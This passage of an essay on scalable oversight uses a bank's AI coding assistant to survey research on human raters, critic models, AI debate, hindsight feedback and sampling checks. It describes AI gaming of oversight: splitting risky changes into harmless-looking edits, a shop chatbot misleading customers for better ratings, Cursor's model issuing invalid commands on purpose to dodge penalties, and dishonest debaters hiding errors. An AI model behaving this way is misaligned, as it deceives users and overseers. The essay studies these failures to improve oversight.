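Raters could avoid these false approvals by rejecting every action they can't judge, but Christiano describes a drawback in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they refuse, he says, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

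Refusing is right when the possible damage is large enough, as with a change that might wipe the ledger. But the rule works only if the rater knows that she can't judge, so she would still approve the resend change. Wen and colleagues recorded their raters' confidence, which gives a rough idea of how often the rule would help. In the programming task, most of the extra false approvals came with 75% confidence, so a rater who approved only when completely sure would have avoided them. In the question task, training increased the number of wrong answers that raters approved with 100% confidence, which the rule would not have prevented. The bonus scheme discouraged raters from answering "50%", so the figures are not exact probabilities.

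Training under the rule could also make this worse. If only changes that the engineer feels she understands go live, the AI earns approval by making changes feel understandable. It might do this by writing clearer code, which would be an improvement, or by splitting one risky change into four small edits that each look harmless.

When the engineer rejects a change under this rule, the AI learns nothing about whether the change is good. If it can already tell which changes she won't understand, rejecting them all gives it no more corrective information than approving them all would. Before it can tell, it learns from her rejections only which changes she doesn't understand.

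A strict rule of rejecting any action the rater cannot judge would block more of the AI's best ideas as the AI improves. Some of those ideas may be safety measures, since Bowkis and colleagues expect that methods for making very advanced AI safe may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. Rejection also isn't always the cautious choice. If the AI proposes an intricate repair to a security hole and the engineer rejects it, the hole stays open.

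Competition makes the rule hard to keep. In the same interview, Christiano says that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, since people who didn't have to keep up with others could go slowly. A bank that rejects every change its engineers can't follow may fall behind one that accepts them, and its managers would have a reason to press the engineer to say "yes".

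The bank could let her give a third answer, "I can't tell", and hold back the changes she marked that way without recording them as bad. The predictor would then not learn to treat her confusion as a judgment about quality, and the bank could count the changes it was holding. It would still go without the good ones among them until someone found a way to judge them.

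## Helping the rater judge better: time, tools, critics and debate

The fewer changes the bank checks, the more effort it can put into each one. If it checks one change in 1,000 with 100 times the usual effort, the total is 100/1,000, or a tenth, of the effort needed to check every change in the ordinary way. In general, checking a share *f* of all actions with *m* times the usual effort takes *f* × *m* times the effort of ordinary checks on all of them. At one check in 1,000, the bank can therefore put up to 1,000 times the usual effort into each check without exceeding the total for ordinary checks on every change.

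Suppose an ordinary look takes 30 seconds, so a thousand of them fill a working day of 8 hours and 20 minutes. The engineer could instead spend the day on ten changes at 50 minutes each, or on a single change. The best choice depends on how many bad changes she catches among those the predictor approves. At the bank, once the predictor has learned to block everything she would reject at an ordinary look, about 2.4% of the approved changes are still bad, and she would pass every one of them after a 30-second look. Assume she would catch 30% of these bad changes if she had good tools and 50 minutes for each, and 50% if she had a whole day for each.

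| Time per change | Changes per day | Catch rate | Bad changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1,000 | 0% | none |
| 50 minutes | 10 | 30% | one every 14 working days |
| 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 | 50% | one every 83 working days |

The all-day check is the most thorough, but it finds a bad change only about every four months. Spending longer on each change helps only while her catch rate rises at least in proportion to the time. Even the 50-minute check in the middle row is practical only with sampling, since checking every change that way would take a hundred engineers.

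The extra effort can also help with changes nobody checks. If the rater has 50 minutes and good tools for every check, the predictor learns to predict the verdicts she reaches under those conditions. This helps only if her catch rate on changes the predictor wrongly approves rises by more than her false alarm rate does.

### More time and better tools

More time helps a rater who has the evidence but too little time to read it, like Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had three minutes per passage. It helps much less if she lacks the knowledge to interpret what she reads. The engineer could spend a week on the nine lines of the resend change without learning how other banks treat repeated messages.

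She could look it up. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested how much that helps in *GPQA*, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave the questions to skilled people from other fields, who could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. These people got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options and 65% for specialists in the right field. The questions were written to resist searching, so most lookups will go better. But half an hour is about sixty times as long as the engineer usually spends on a check, and here it did not come close to making up for missing expertise. A bank that can afford one long check might do better to pay someone from the receiving bank for an hour.

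Tools can also waste the rater's time. The predictor already has the results of the automated tests, so an engineer who spends her 50 minutes rerunning them learns nothing beyond what the predictor has. Replaying a month of transfers with some replies removed, however, produces facts that neither she nor the predictor had.

A language model can also serve as a tool, even if it is unreliable. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people chat with a model while they answered difficult questions. The people did better than either they or the model had done alone, so they must have rejected some of its wrong suggestions and accepted right answers that they would not have found themselves. That is encouraging for the bank, but an engineer who asks the same AI that proposed the change may only hear its original reasoning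 again.

### A model that looks for faults

A *critic* is a model that reads an action and points out what may be wrong with it. It can help because confirming a fault is often much easier than finding one. A critic reviewing the resend change might write that the customer will pay twice if the payment arrived and only the reply was lost. The engineer had not thought of this, but she can test it in a few minutes by replaying one such transfer.

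In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries. People who saw the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were also harder to criticize, which partly offset the gain. The researchers also found signs that a model may recognize a bad answer without being able to say what is wrong with it. Such recognition helps a rater only if the model's verdict is trustworthy without an explanation.

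McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, tested critics on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. As part of the training, contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, which gave the researchers known bugs to test the critics on. The critics caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". Those errors matter most for the bank's problem, because a predictor trained on the raters' verdicts would have missed them too.

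Both groups found that critics also report faults that don't exist. Suppose a critic objects to half of the bad changes the predictor approves and to 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 approved changes, 24 are bad. The critic objects to 12 of these and to about 98 good ones, so only 11% of its objections are right.

The engineer should therefore test each objection before blocking a change. Suppose she replays the transfers each time, and this lets her reject nine in ten of the invented faults and confirm all of the real ones. She then blocks 12 bad changes and about 10 good ones, so 55% of the changes she blocks are bad. Checking the invented faults takes time, but far fewer of them lead to wrong verdicts. An engineer without time to test the objections gets little of this benefit. In McAleese and colleagues' experiments, people working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic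 did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

If a critic invents a fault, someone can look for it and find that it isn't there. It is harder to notice when a critic misses a fault because it shares the AI's blind spots. If the critic learned about payment software from the same material as the AI, it may also assume that other banks drop repeated messages. It will then raise no objection, which will make the engineer more confident in a bad change. Leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying the critic from a competitor only partly solves this. Rewarding a critic for objections that raters find convincing would bring back the problem of persuasive arguments, which is one reason to train it on planted bugs.

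A critic costs far less than an engineer, so the bank can also run one on every change, and probably should. But once the AI has the critic's objections before it acts, a rater who only repeats them adds no new information. The engineer's limited time would then be better spent on faults that the critic tends to miss.

### Letting two models argue

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, with each trained to win. Each system therefore has a reason to show the judge flaws in the other's answer that she would miss on her own. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that honest argument would be the winning strategy even when both debaters know far more than the judge.

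"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on handwritten digits, with a judge that saw only a few pixels of each. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge recognized 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters chose the six pixels, each trying to persuade the judge of a different digit, it recognized 88.9%. The paper also proves that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time.

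Language models do not debate perfectly, and results with them have been mixed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate, against 60% without help. Much of this gain may be due to the debaters quoting the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as the judges. On questions about hidden texts, debate again did better than letting the judge answer directly. On mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it helped only sometimes.

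An engineer who reviews the resend change can see the code, as in the second kind of task, but not the other bank's system, as in the first. A debater with access to the other bank's documentation could quote it to her. For the many changes she can't judge even with all the relevant material, the visible-evidence results apply most directly.

### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when debate helps a judge who can see everything. The tasks were 976 programming problems, where a set of tests decides whether a solution is right, and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, where the solution has to match a hidden grid exactly. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. After two rounds of arguments, a weaker model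 judged whether the solution was right.

They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues its case and nobody replies. In some earlier experiments, the consultant had to defend an answer it might not have believed, which made debate look better. Here the proposer always defended its own solution.

Plain accuracy would have been a poor measure. One of the proposers solved about 74% of the programming problems, so a judge that approved everything would have been right 74% of the time while catching no mistakes. Elasky and colleagues used *macro-F1*, which they calculated separately for right and wrong solutions and then averaged. For each of these two classes,

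F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *a* + *b*)

where *h* is the number of solutions the judge correctly puts in the class, *a* the number it wrongly puts there and *b* the number it wrongly leaves out. The judge that approves everything has an F1 of 85% for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of only 43%.

They ran five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The last column of the table gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had worked through the solution on its own.

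| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Judge verified: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
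| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped three of the judges a good deal and made no detectable difference to the other two. The first gain is the least certain, because that judge did better under consultancy when given simpler instructions, which shrank the advantage of debate to 7.3 points. The gains therefore range from about 7 to 16 points, and better instructions might have shrunk the other gains too.

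Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. For the three judges that benefited, the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected (the false alarm rate in the bank example) hardly changed. A one-sided explanation had made the judges more willing to approve a solution, whether or not it was right. The critic gave them something specific to look at, such as an input on which the program fails.

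This is the kind of improvement the bank needs. Suppose that under consultancy the judge approves half of all wrong solutions. A predictor trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to block the other half, and further checks by the same judge would then catch nothing. If debate cuts false approvals from 50% to 40%, the judge now rejects at least 10 of every 50 wrong solutions that got past the predictor, so its catch rate on those rises from zero to at least a fifth. The 50% is made up, but any real reduction in false approvals would raise the catch rate above zero.

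### When the critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues attribute the differences among the five pairings to two conditions. The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does without any arguments, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to verify. Neither condition held in the two pairings that gained nothing. One critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the other was only 0.7 points better.

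Judging a solution was easier than producing one in all five pairings, and models that solved 60–74% of the problems could judge 76–91% of solutions correctly. But judging is easier for the weaker model too, so this is little evidence of whether the critic has any information that the judge lacks.

The second condition is visible in the transcripts. Without a critic, the smaller gpt-oss model worked through the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in 31%, and otherwise mostly summarized what the two sides had said. Human raters who skim after seeing an AI's answer do something similar. Elasky and colleagues reviewed only a sample of the programming transcripts, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

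The judges that benefited ended up about as good as their critics, with macro-F1 scores within three points of the critics' scores. A weak judge can therefore correct a strong model, as Gemini 3 Flash did even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight. But it seems to have done so by adopting a better verdict from a copy of the strong model. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions, and a judge that follows such a critic will approve those solutions too.

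Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94–99% of cases, so rebuttals added little. For a single verdict, one independent critique is about as good as a debate and uses fewer resources. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second advocate did not help judges as much, so the critic's benefit, at least on those problems, did not come just from giving judges more text to read.

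The experiment tested only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits these cases. The three successful pairings also contained the most capable models, and two of the three worked on the puzzles, which are much harder than the programming problems. The critic's advantage might have caused the success, or it might just accompany a generally stronger pair of models. The experiment also did not include training, which could favor mistakes that a critic misses just as it favors those that human raters miss.

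Helping the rater may work less well as the AI gets stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared four games in which weaker models oversee stronger ones. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but the success rate in every game fell as the gap grew.

### An error that nobody can find

An opponent is useful only if it can find the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which they found when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which every step looks plausible but at least one is wrong, without knowing which. The honest opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to say where the argument fails.

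For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. He divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but to find it she would have to factor the number, which could take longer than she has. If she challenges a range at random, the statement about it will almost certainly be true, and the judge will think her objection has failed.

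The earlier proof about perfect play doesn't cover this, because a perfect player would find the factor. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to say which is false. The prover then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until what remains is simple enough for the judge.

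In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Across a thousand ranges, it then expects one false statement, which is correct. The prover gains nothing on average by claiming that the estimate for some range is too low. The range is usually empty, but the 99.9% estimate already allows for that. He could beat the estimates only if he knew where the factor was, and he doesn't, so the honest side is no longer at a disadvantage when it can't find the error.

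Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that under certain conditions an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. The main condition is *stability*, which roughly means that the conclusion must not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the steps. The claim that the number is prime is unstable, because the conclusion depends on the difference between 99.9% and 100% for each range. An honest debater whose only argument is unstable could lose even though the claim is true. So the theorem removes an advantage of dishonest debaters, but it leaves open how many important claims have stable arguments and whether training would lead real models to the winning strategies.

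The theory also assumes that the judge's answers to the smallest questions are correct. If a debate about the resend change depended on whether other banks drop repeated messages, and the engineer wrongly thought they all do, the bank would approve the change even though the protocol had worked as designed.

Elasky and colleagues say that the problem of obfuscated arguments does not apply directly to their experiment, which had a different structure. The wrong programs in it were also fairly easy to expose, since one failing input proves a program wrong. It is harder to know what would count as exposing a bad research plan.

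### Where no test can decide

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied a task of that kind, judging proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

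The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a preference with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points. A model has to guess which proposal that researcher preferred. To see how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared the preferences with scores from researchers who had not been in the same discussion. The two agreed 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% in a stricter comparison that counted only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

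The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferences 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time. Guessing at random 92 times would give a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

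The comparison is a little unfair to the models. A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including reading and discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More effort seemed to help Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with effort in both versions of the test.

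Some of the models' errors were systematic. Each proposal answered a particular question, and Baig and colleagues asked their raters to give little weight to how well it did so. The models received the same instruction but often did not follow it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

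A high score on *TASTE* also may not show a bank that a model would be a good critic for such work. The correct answer in each pair is one researcher's preference, so the test measures how well a model predicts an expert, which is what the predictor does. Some models did better when given examples of the researchers' earlier preferences. Baig and colleagues read the reasons these models gave and found that the models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

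The human results are more useful for deciding how to help raters. Before any discussion, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. After discussion, their agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose from 59% to 68% among judgments they were strongly confident in, but fell from 53% to 49% among all judgments. The samples are small, and the discussion may have helped people recognize which of their opinions deserved confidence as much as it improved those opinions.

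The recorded discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found the text confusing, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Together these make up about a third of the disagreements, and more time, a clearer text or a good search tool could have prevented many of them. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weights to qualities such as importance and novelty. A bank could settle that by deciding what it wants, but more checking would not reveal the right weights.

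The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique that works on one model would work on others. The researchers could not have settled these by arguing longer, because nobody had run the experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) runs the experiments that models and experts design and scores them by their measured results. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task and only their best attempt counted, but the best model still beat them.

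## Judging an action after its results are known

The engineer approved the resend change because she didn't know how other banks treat repeated messages. A month later she may still not know, but she can reject the change because a customer's statement now shows the same payment twice. The predictor could not have predicted this rejection when the change went live, however accurately it modeled her habits, because the rejection depends on something that hadn't happened yet. A later check can therefore provide corrective information even when the rater has no more expertise than before.

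Christiano's loop allows the engineer to judge a change after its results are known, because changes go ahead without waiting for her answer. The bank can wait a month before asking her about each sampled change. The predictor then learns to estimate what she will say once she has seen the results. It doesn't have those results when it acts, but it can learn which kinds of changes tend to lead to complaints.

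### A forecast, a simulation and a result

A rater who wants to judge an action by its consequences can forecast them herself, usually with the AI's own explanation in front of her. She can also have a model simulate what would probably happen, or she can wait for the results.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts with simulations in *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"). They worried that an AI trained on ratings from the end of a conversation would get higher ratings by making the user's forecast too optimistic. In their analysis, a forecast averages the value of the outcome over the user's beliefs about the world, which the AI can change by what it says. A simulation averages it using a separate model of the world, which doesn't take the conversation as input. That model may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the AI told the user, so the AI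 gains nothing by misleading her.

The main test used a chatbot in an online shop. A customer needs a television with a certain feature, and only the chatbot can see which of three sets have it. The customer scores 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a set without the feature. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when a suitable set costs $1,438 scores 0.77. During training, a language model played the customers. One version of the chatbot learned from preferences these customers gave right after talking to it, and another from preferences they gave after finding out whether the purchase met their needs.

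Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of the two chatbots. The participants rated the service, and those who had bought an item learned whether it had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
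| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Anyone who looked only at the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

The chatbot already had the product facts, though, so hindsight gave the customers no information that the chatbot lacked. Training on hindsight feedback made it more honest but didn't teach it anything about televisions. This is probably why a mediocre simulator was good enough. In a test with simulated customers, training on immediate feedback led to an average purchase score of −0.71. Hindsight feedback raised the score to 0.18 with a large model as the simulator and to 0.12 with the chatbot's own small model.

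If the bank's AI knows that the resend change makes customers pay twice but leaves this out of its explanation, a simulation based on the AI's knowledge could expose the problem. But if the AI wrongly believes that all banks drop repeated messages, the simulated customers will pay once and the engineer will approve the change.

Training can also teach an AI to exploit a simulator's mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model proposes research ideas and is rewarded according to how well a second model predicts they will work. When the second model stayed fixed, the gap between predicted and real rewards grew to about 2.0 after 96 training steps. When the researchers repeatedly recalibrated it on real experiments, the gap was 0.85 at step 96 and 0.17 by step 128. Real results are therefore needed to keep the simulator accurate. Liang and colleagues' argument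 covers an AI that might lie about an action, but an AI that also chooses the actions can drift toward those the simulator overrates. At the bank, that would mean more changes like the resend one.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, replaced the simulation with users' real follow-up messages. They showed a model the user's next message, worked out how this would have changed its previous answer, and trained it toward the changed answer. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised one model's score on a test of following instructions from 83.9 to 85.0, with similarly modest gains elsewhere. Some of these messages report results, such as a program crash, but others only express an immediate reaction, such as a complaint that the answer was too long.

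### What a complaint adds

Models can find many of their own mistakes, but a user's complaint can help them repair more. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this on 500 hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in good answers and write a complaint explaining how to fix each one. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to repair the answers. Seeing the complaint raised the share of answers repaired from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B.

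They also tested whether a model can recognize a repair that it could not have made itself. They used pairs of answers by the small model in which only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the error, so they knew which was better. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error without help, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint to repair it. A critic built from the same model would therefore be weakest on the mistakes that the model is least able to fix.

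The study's title overstates the result, since a judge that is right 72% of the time detects most of the repairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only speculate that the complaints contain something the models have not learned. The judges did worse on harder comparisons. When only one of Gemini 3 Flash's two attempts had fixed a planted error, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the successful attempt 54.6% of the time. In real conversations the figure was 34%, but there the researchers were much less sure which answers had solved the problem. Their automatic labels agreed with a human annotator's only slightly more often than chance.

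The complaints in the main experiment were much more informative than an ordinary rejection, because they explained how to fix the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried a bare message that something was wrong, which is closer to what the engineer provides when she presses "reject". This message raised Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate from 86.3% to 89.7%, which means it led the model to repair about a quarter of the errors it would otherwise have missed, compared with about two-thirds for the full complaint. So the bank would do well to have the engineer write down what went wrong.

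The study doesn't support ordinary approval in the same way. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out positive feedback, and a model that knew where the planted errors were wrote the complaints about them. An engineer who approves the resend change lacks that knowledge. A customer who overlooks the second payment on her statement doesn't complain, and the bank can't distinguish her silence from a satisfied customer's.

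### Three changes at the bank

Suppose a change makes the software reject account numbers that begin with zero. Failed payments fill the error log within hours, customers call, and the bank undoes the change the next morning. The sampled check adds almost nothing here, because the bank can watch the error log after every change, not just after the one in a thousand that the engineer reviews.

Another change converts some foreign payments at the previous day's exchange rate, which costs the bank about $400 per working day. Nobody notices until the annual audit, when the loss has reached $100,000. By then the AI has made another 250,000 changes, some of which may have the same fault. In Christiano's low-stakes argument, waiting a year instead of a day for new data makes the allowed loss 250 times as large.

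Checking sooner might miss the problem. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight becomes more accurate the longer the period it covers, because less of the outcome remains unseen. If each day counts 1% less than the day before, the share of the possible consequences that is still to come after a month is at most

0.99³¹ ≈ 73%

After a year it is about 2.5%. A rater who judges early can also favor the wrong action. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), chatbots that sought a relationship with their users improved people's mood right after a conversation, but did not improve their psychological and social health over a month.

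The resend change is worse, because the engineer may never see the harm it does. She reads the payment system's log, where the number of unanswered transfers has dropped to almost nothing. The double payments appear on customers' statements and in complaints to the branches, which she doesn't read. When she reviews the change after a month, she sees an improvement and approves it more confidently than before. Showing her the complaints would solve this, even if she got no better at judging code.

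One of Liang and colleagues' chatbots exploited a similar gap. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Although the chatbot had been trained on simulated results, it told him that only the $950 model had them, when a $770 model did too. The customer would later see that his racks adjusted, but the simulated results did not cover the machines he hadn't bought.

Real ratings also depend on whether users notice the harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed over 500,000 interactions that users of the chatbot Claude had rated. Thumbs-up ratings were much rarer than average when users had acted on the AI's words in ways that conflicted with their own values, such as by sending a message it had drafted. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Thumbs-up ratings were more common than average when the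 AI had led users to believe something false. This second result is better evidence that ratings depend on noticing the harm, since most of those users went on believing what the AI had told them.

### Tracing a result to its cause

Even when raters can see a result, they can't use it to correct the AI if they don't know which action caused it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75% followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. Without a comparison group, the researchers could easily have credited the AI with improvements that would have happened anyway.

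A rater who sees a bad result can just as easily blame an action that did not cause it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week study in which people who used a chatbot more fared worse. Participants chose how much to use it, so those who were already unhappy may have used it more.

Unlike these researchers, the bank can send a random half of its transfers through the new code. If double payments appear only in that half, the resend change caused them. This test works less well for changes that affect all transfers at once, such as the nightly update of the exchange-rate tables.

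A traced result shows what the action did but, as *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) points out, not what the right action would have been. Someone at the bank has to work out that a resent transfer needs an identifier the receiving bank can recognize. Identifying the faulty step also matters. In *HINT-SD* (2026), a comment on an AI agent's failed attempt was more useful when the agent received it just before the faulty step than at the start of the task.

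### When the AI shapes its own record

Results are harder to fake than a persuasive explanation, but an AI can influence which results people count. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its programming model on real users' reactions, producing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the earlier version's, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

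The training also taught the model to avoid penalties in unwanted ways. Cursor's engineers had been discarding cases in which the model issued an invalid command, so when the model was likely to fail, it could avoid a penalty by issuing such a command on purpose. They fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later the model began to ask users questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

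Jackson and colleagues think such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulated tests, and that each trick works like a bug report. That seems right as long as the users can see the failure. But if the engineer has let the AI delete the log of unanswered transfers after a day, a check a month later will have less evidence of double payments.

The harm also has to be reversible. The bank can refund a double payment, but it can't make a leaked list of account balances secret again. Rejecting the action later would protect only future customers, and if a change had wiped the ledger, the bank might have no future customers. The problem may be most serious in research on making advanced AI safe, which lacks safe feedback loops, according to Bowkis and colleagues.

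### Good decisions that end badly

Results are also noisy. A sound change might go live an hour before another bank's network fails, and the engineer might blame the change for the failed transfers. Psychologists use the term *outcome bias* for judging a decision by how it turned out, even if nobody could have predicted the outcome. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) lists it among the well-evidenced biases. Hiding the result from the engineer would remove the bias, but she would then approve the resend change again.

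The bank can keep the evidence and reduce the noise by pooling results. Suppose it wants to know whether 2% or 4% of the AI's changes cause a failure. Fifty results are too few to tell, because the bank would expect one failure at the lower rate and two at the higher, and even at 4% it has a 13% chance of seeing none.

With *n* independent results and a failure rate *p*, the expected number of failures is *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). The bank needs an alarm threshold that a 2% rate rarely exceeds and a 4% rate rarely falls below. If it accepts a 5% chance of each mistake, the threshold has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the first expected number and 1.645 below the second:

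0.02*n* + 1.645 √(0.0196*n*) = 0.04*n* − 1.645 √(0.0384*n*)

Dividing by √*n* and rearranging gives

√*n* = 1.645 × (0.140 + 0.196) / 0.02 ≈ 27.6

so *n* is about 764. The bank would expect about 15 failures at the lower rate and 31 at the higher, and should raise the alarm at 22. If it wanted to compare two versions of the AI without knowing either failure rate in advance, it would need about 1,570 results from each.

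At one check a day, the engineer would need three years to collect 764 results. If failures show up in an automatic record, the bank collects that many in less than a day, plus however long the failures take to appear. Noise is therefore a much bigger problem for harms that only a person can recognize.

The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If one network failure spoils many changes at once, their results are correlated, and the formula for the effective number of judges applies to them too. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two results from the same week, that week's results give no more information than 100 independent ones, however many there are. So the bank would have to collect its 764 results over many weeks.

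Repeated tests of AI agents have a similar problem. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as spotting important news, using several weeks of recorded news and market data. On every task, differences between repeated runs of the same agent were the largest source of variation in the scores. Some of this was luck on individual decisions, which evens out over a longer run. But some agents repeated a mistake throughout a run, such as sleeping for too long between tasks. A longer run would not average that out, so a bank that tries each version of its AI only once could easily pick the wrong one.

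Pooling works poorly for rare disasters. If a change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping the ledger, an engineer who judges it by its result will approve it 999 times out of 1,000. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 3,000 such changes without an accident before it could be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 1,000. If the risk really is 1 in 1,000, the bank has about a 95% chance of losing the ledger while making those changes. For changes like this, a careful forecast is better than waiting for the results, even if the forecaster is often wrong.

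## Which actions to check, and how to test the check

A check uncovers a fault only if the chosen change contains it and the engineer notices it. Suppose a particular fault appears in a share *f* of the changes she checks, and she catches it with probability *s* when she sees it. One check uncovers the fault with probability *fs*, so the probability that *n* checks uncover it at least once is

1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

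The table applies this to a fault in 0.5% of the checked changes. At one check a day, 500 checks take two working years.

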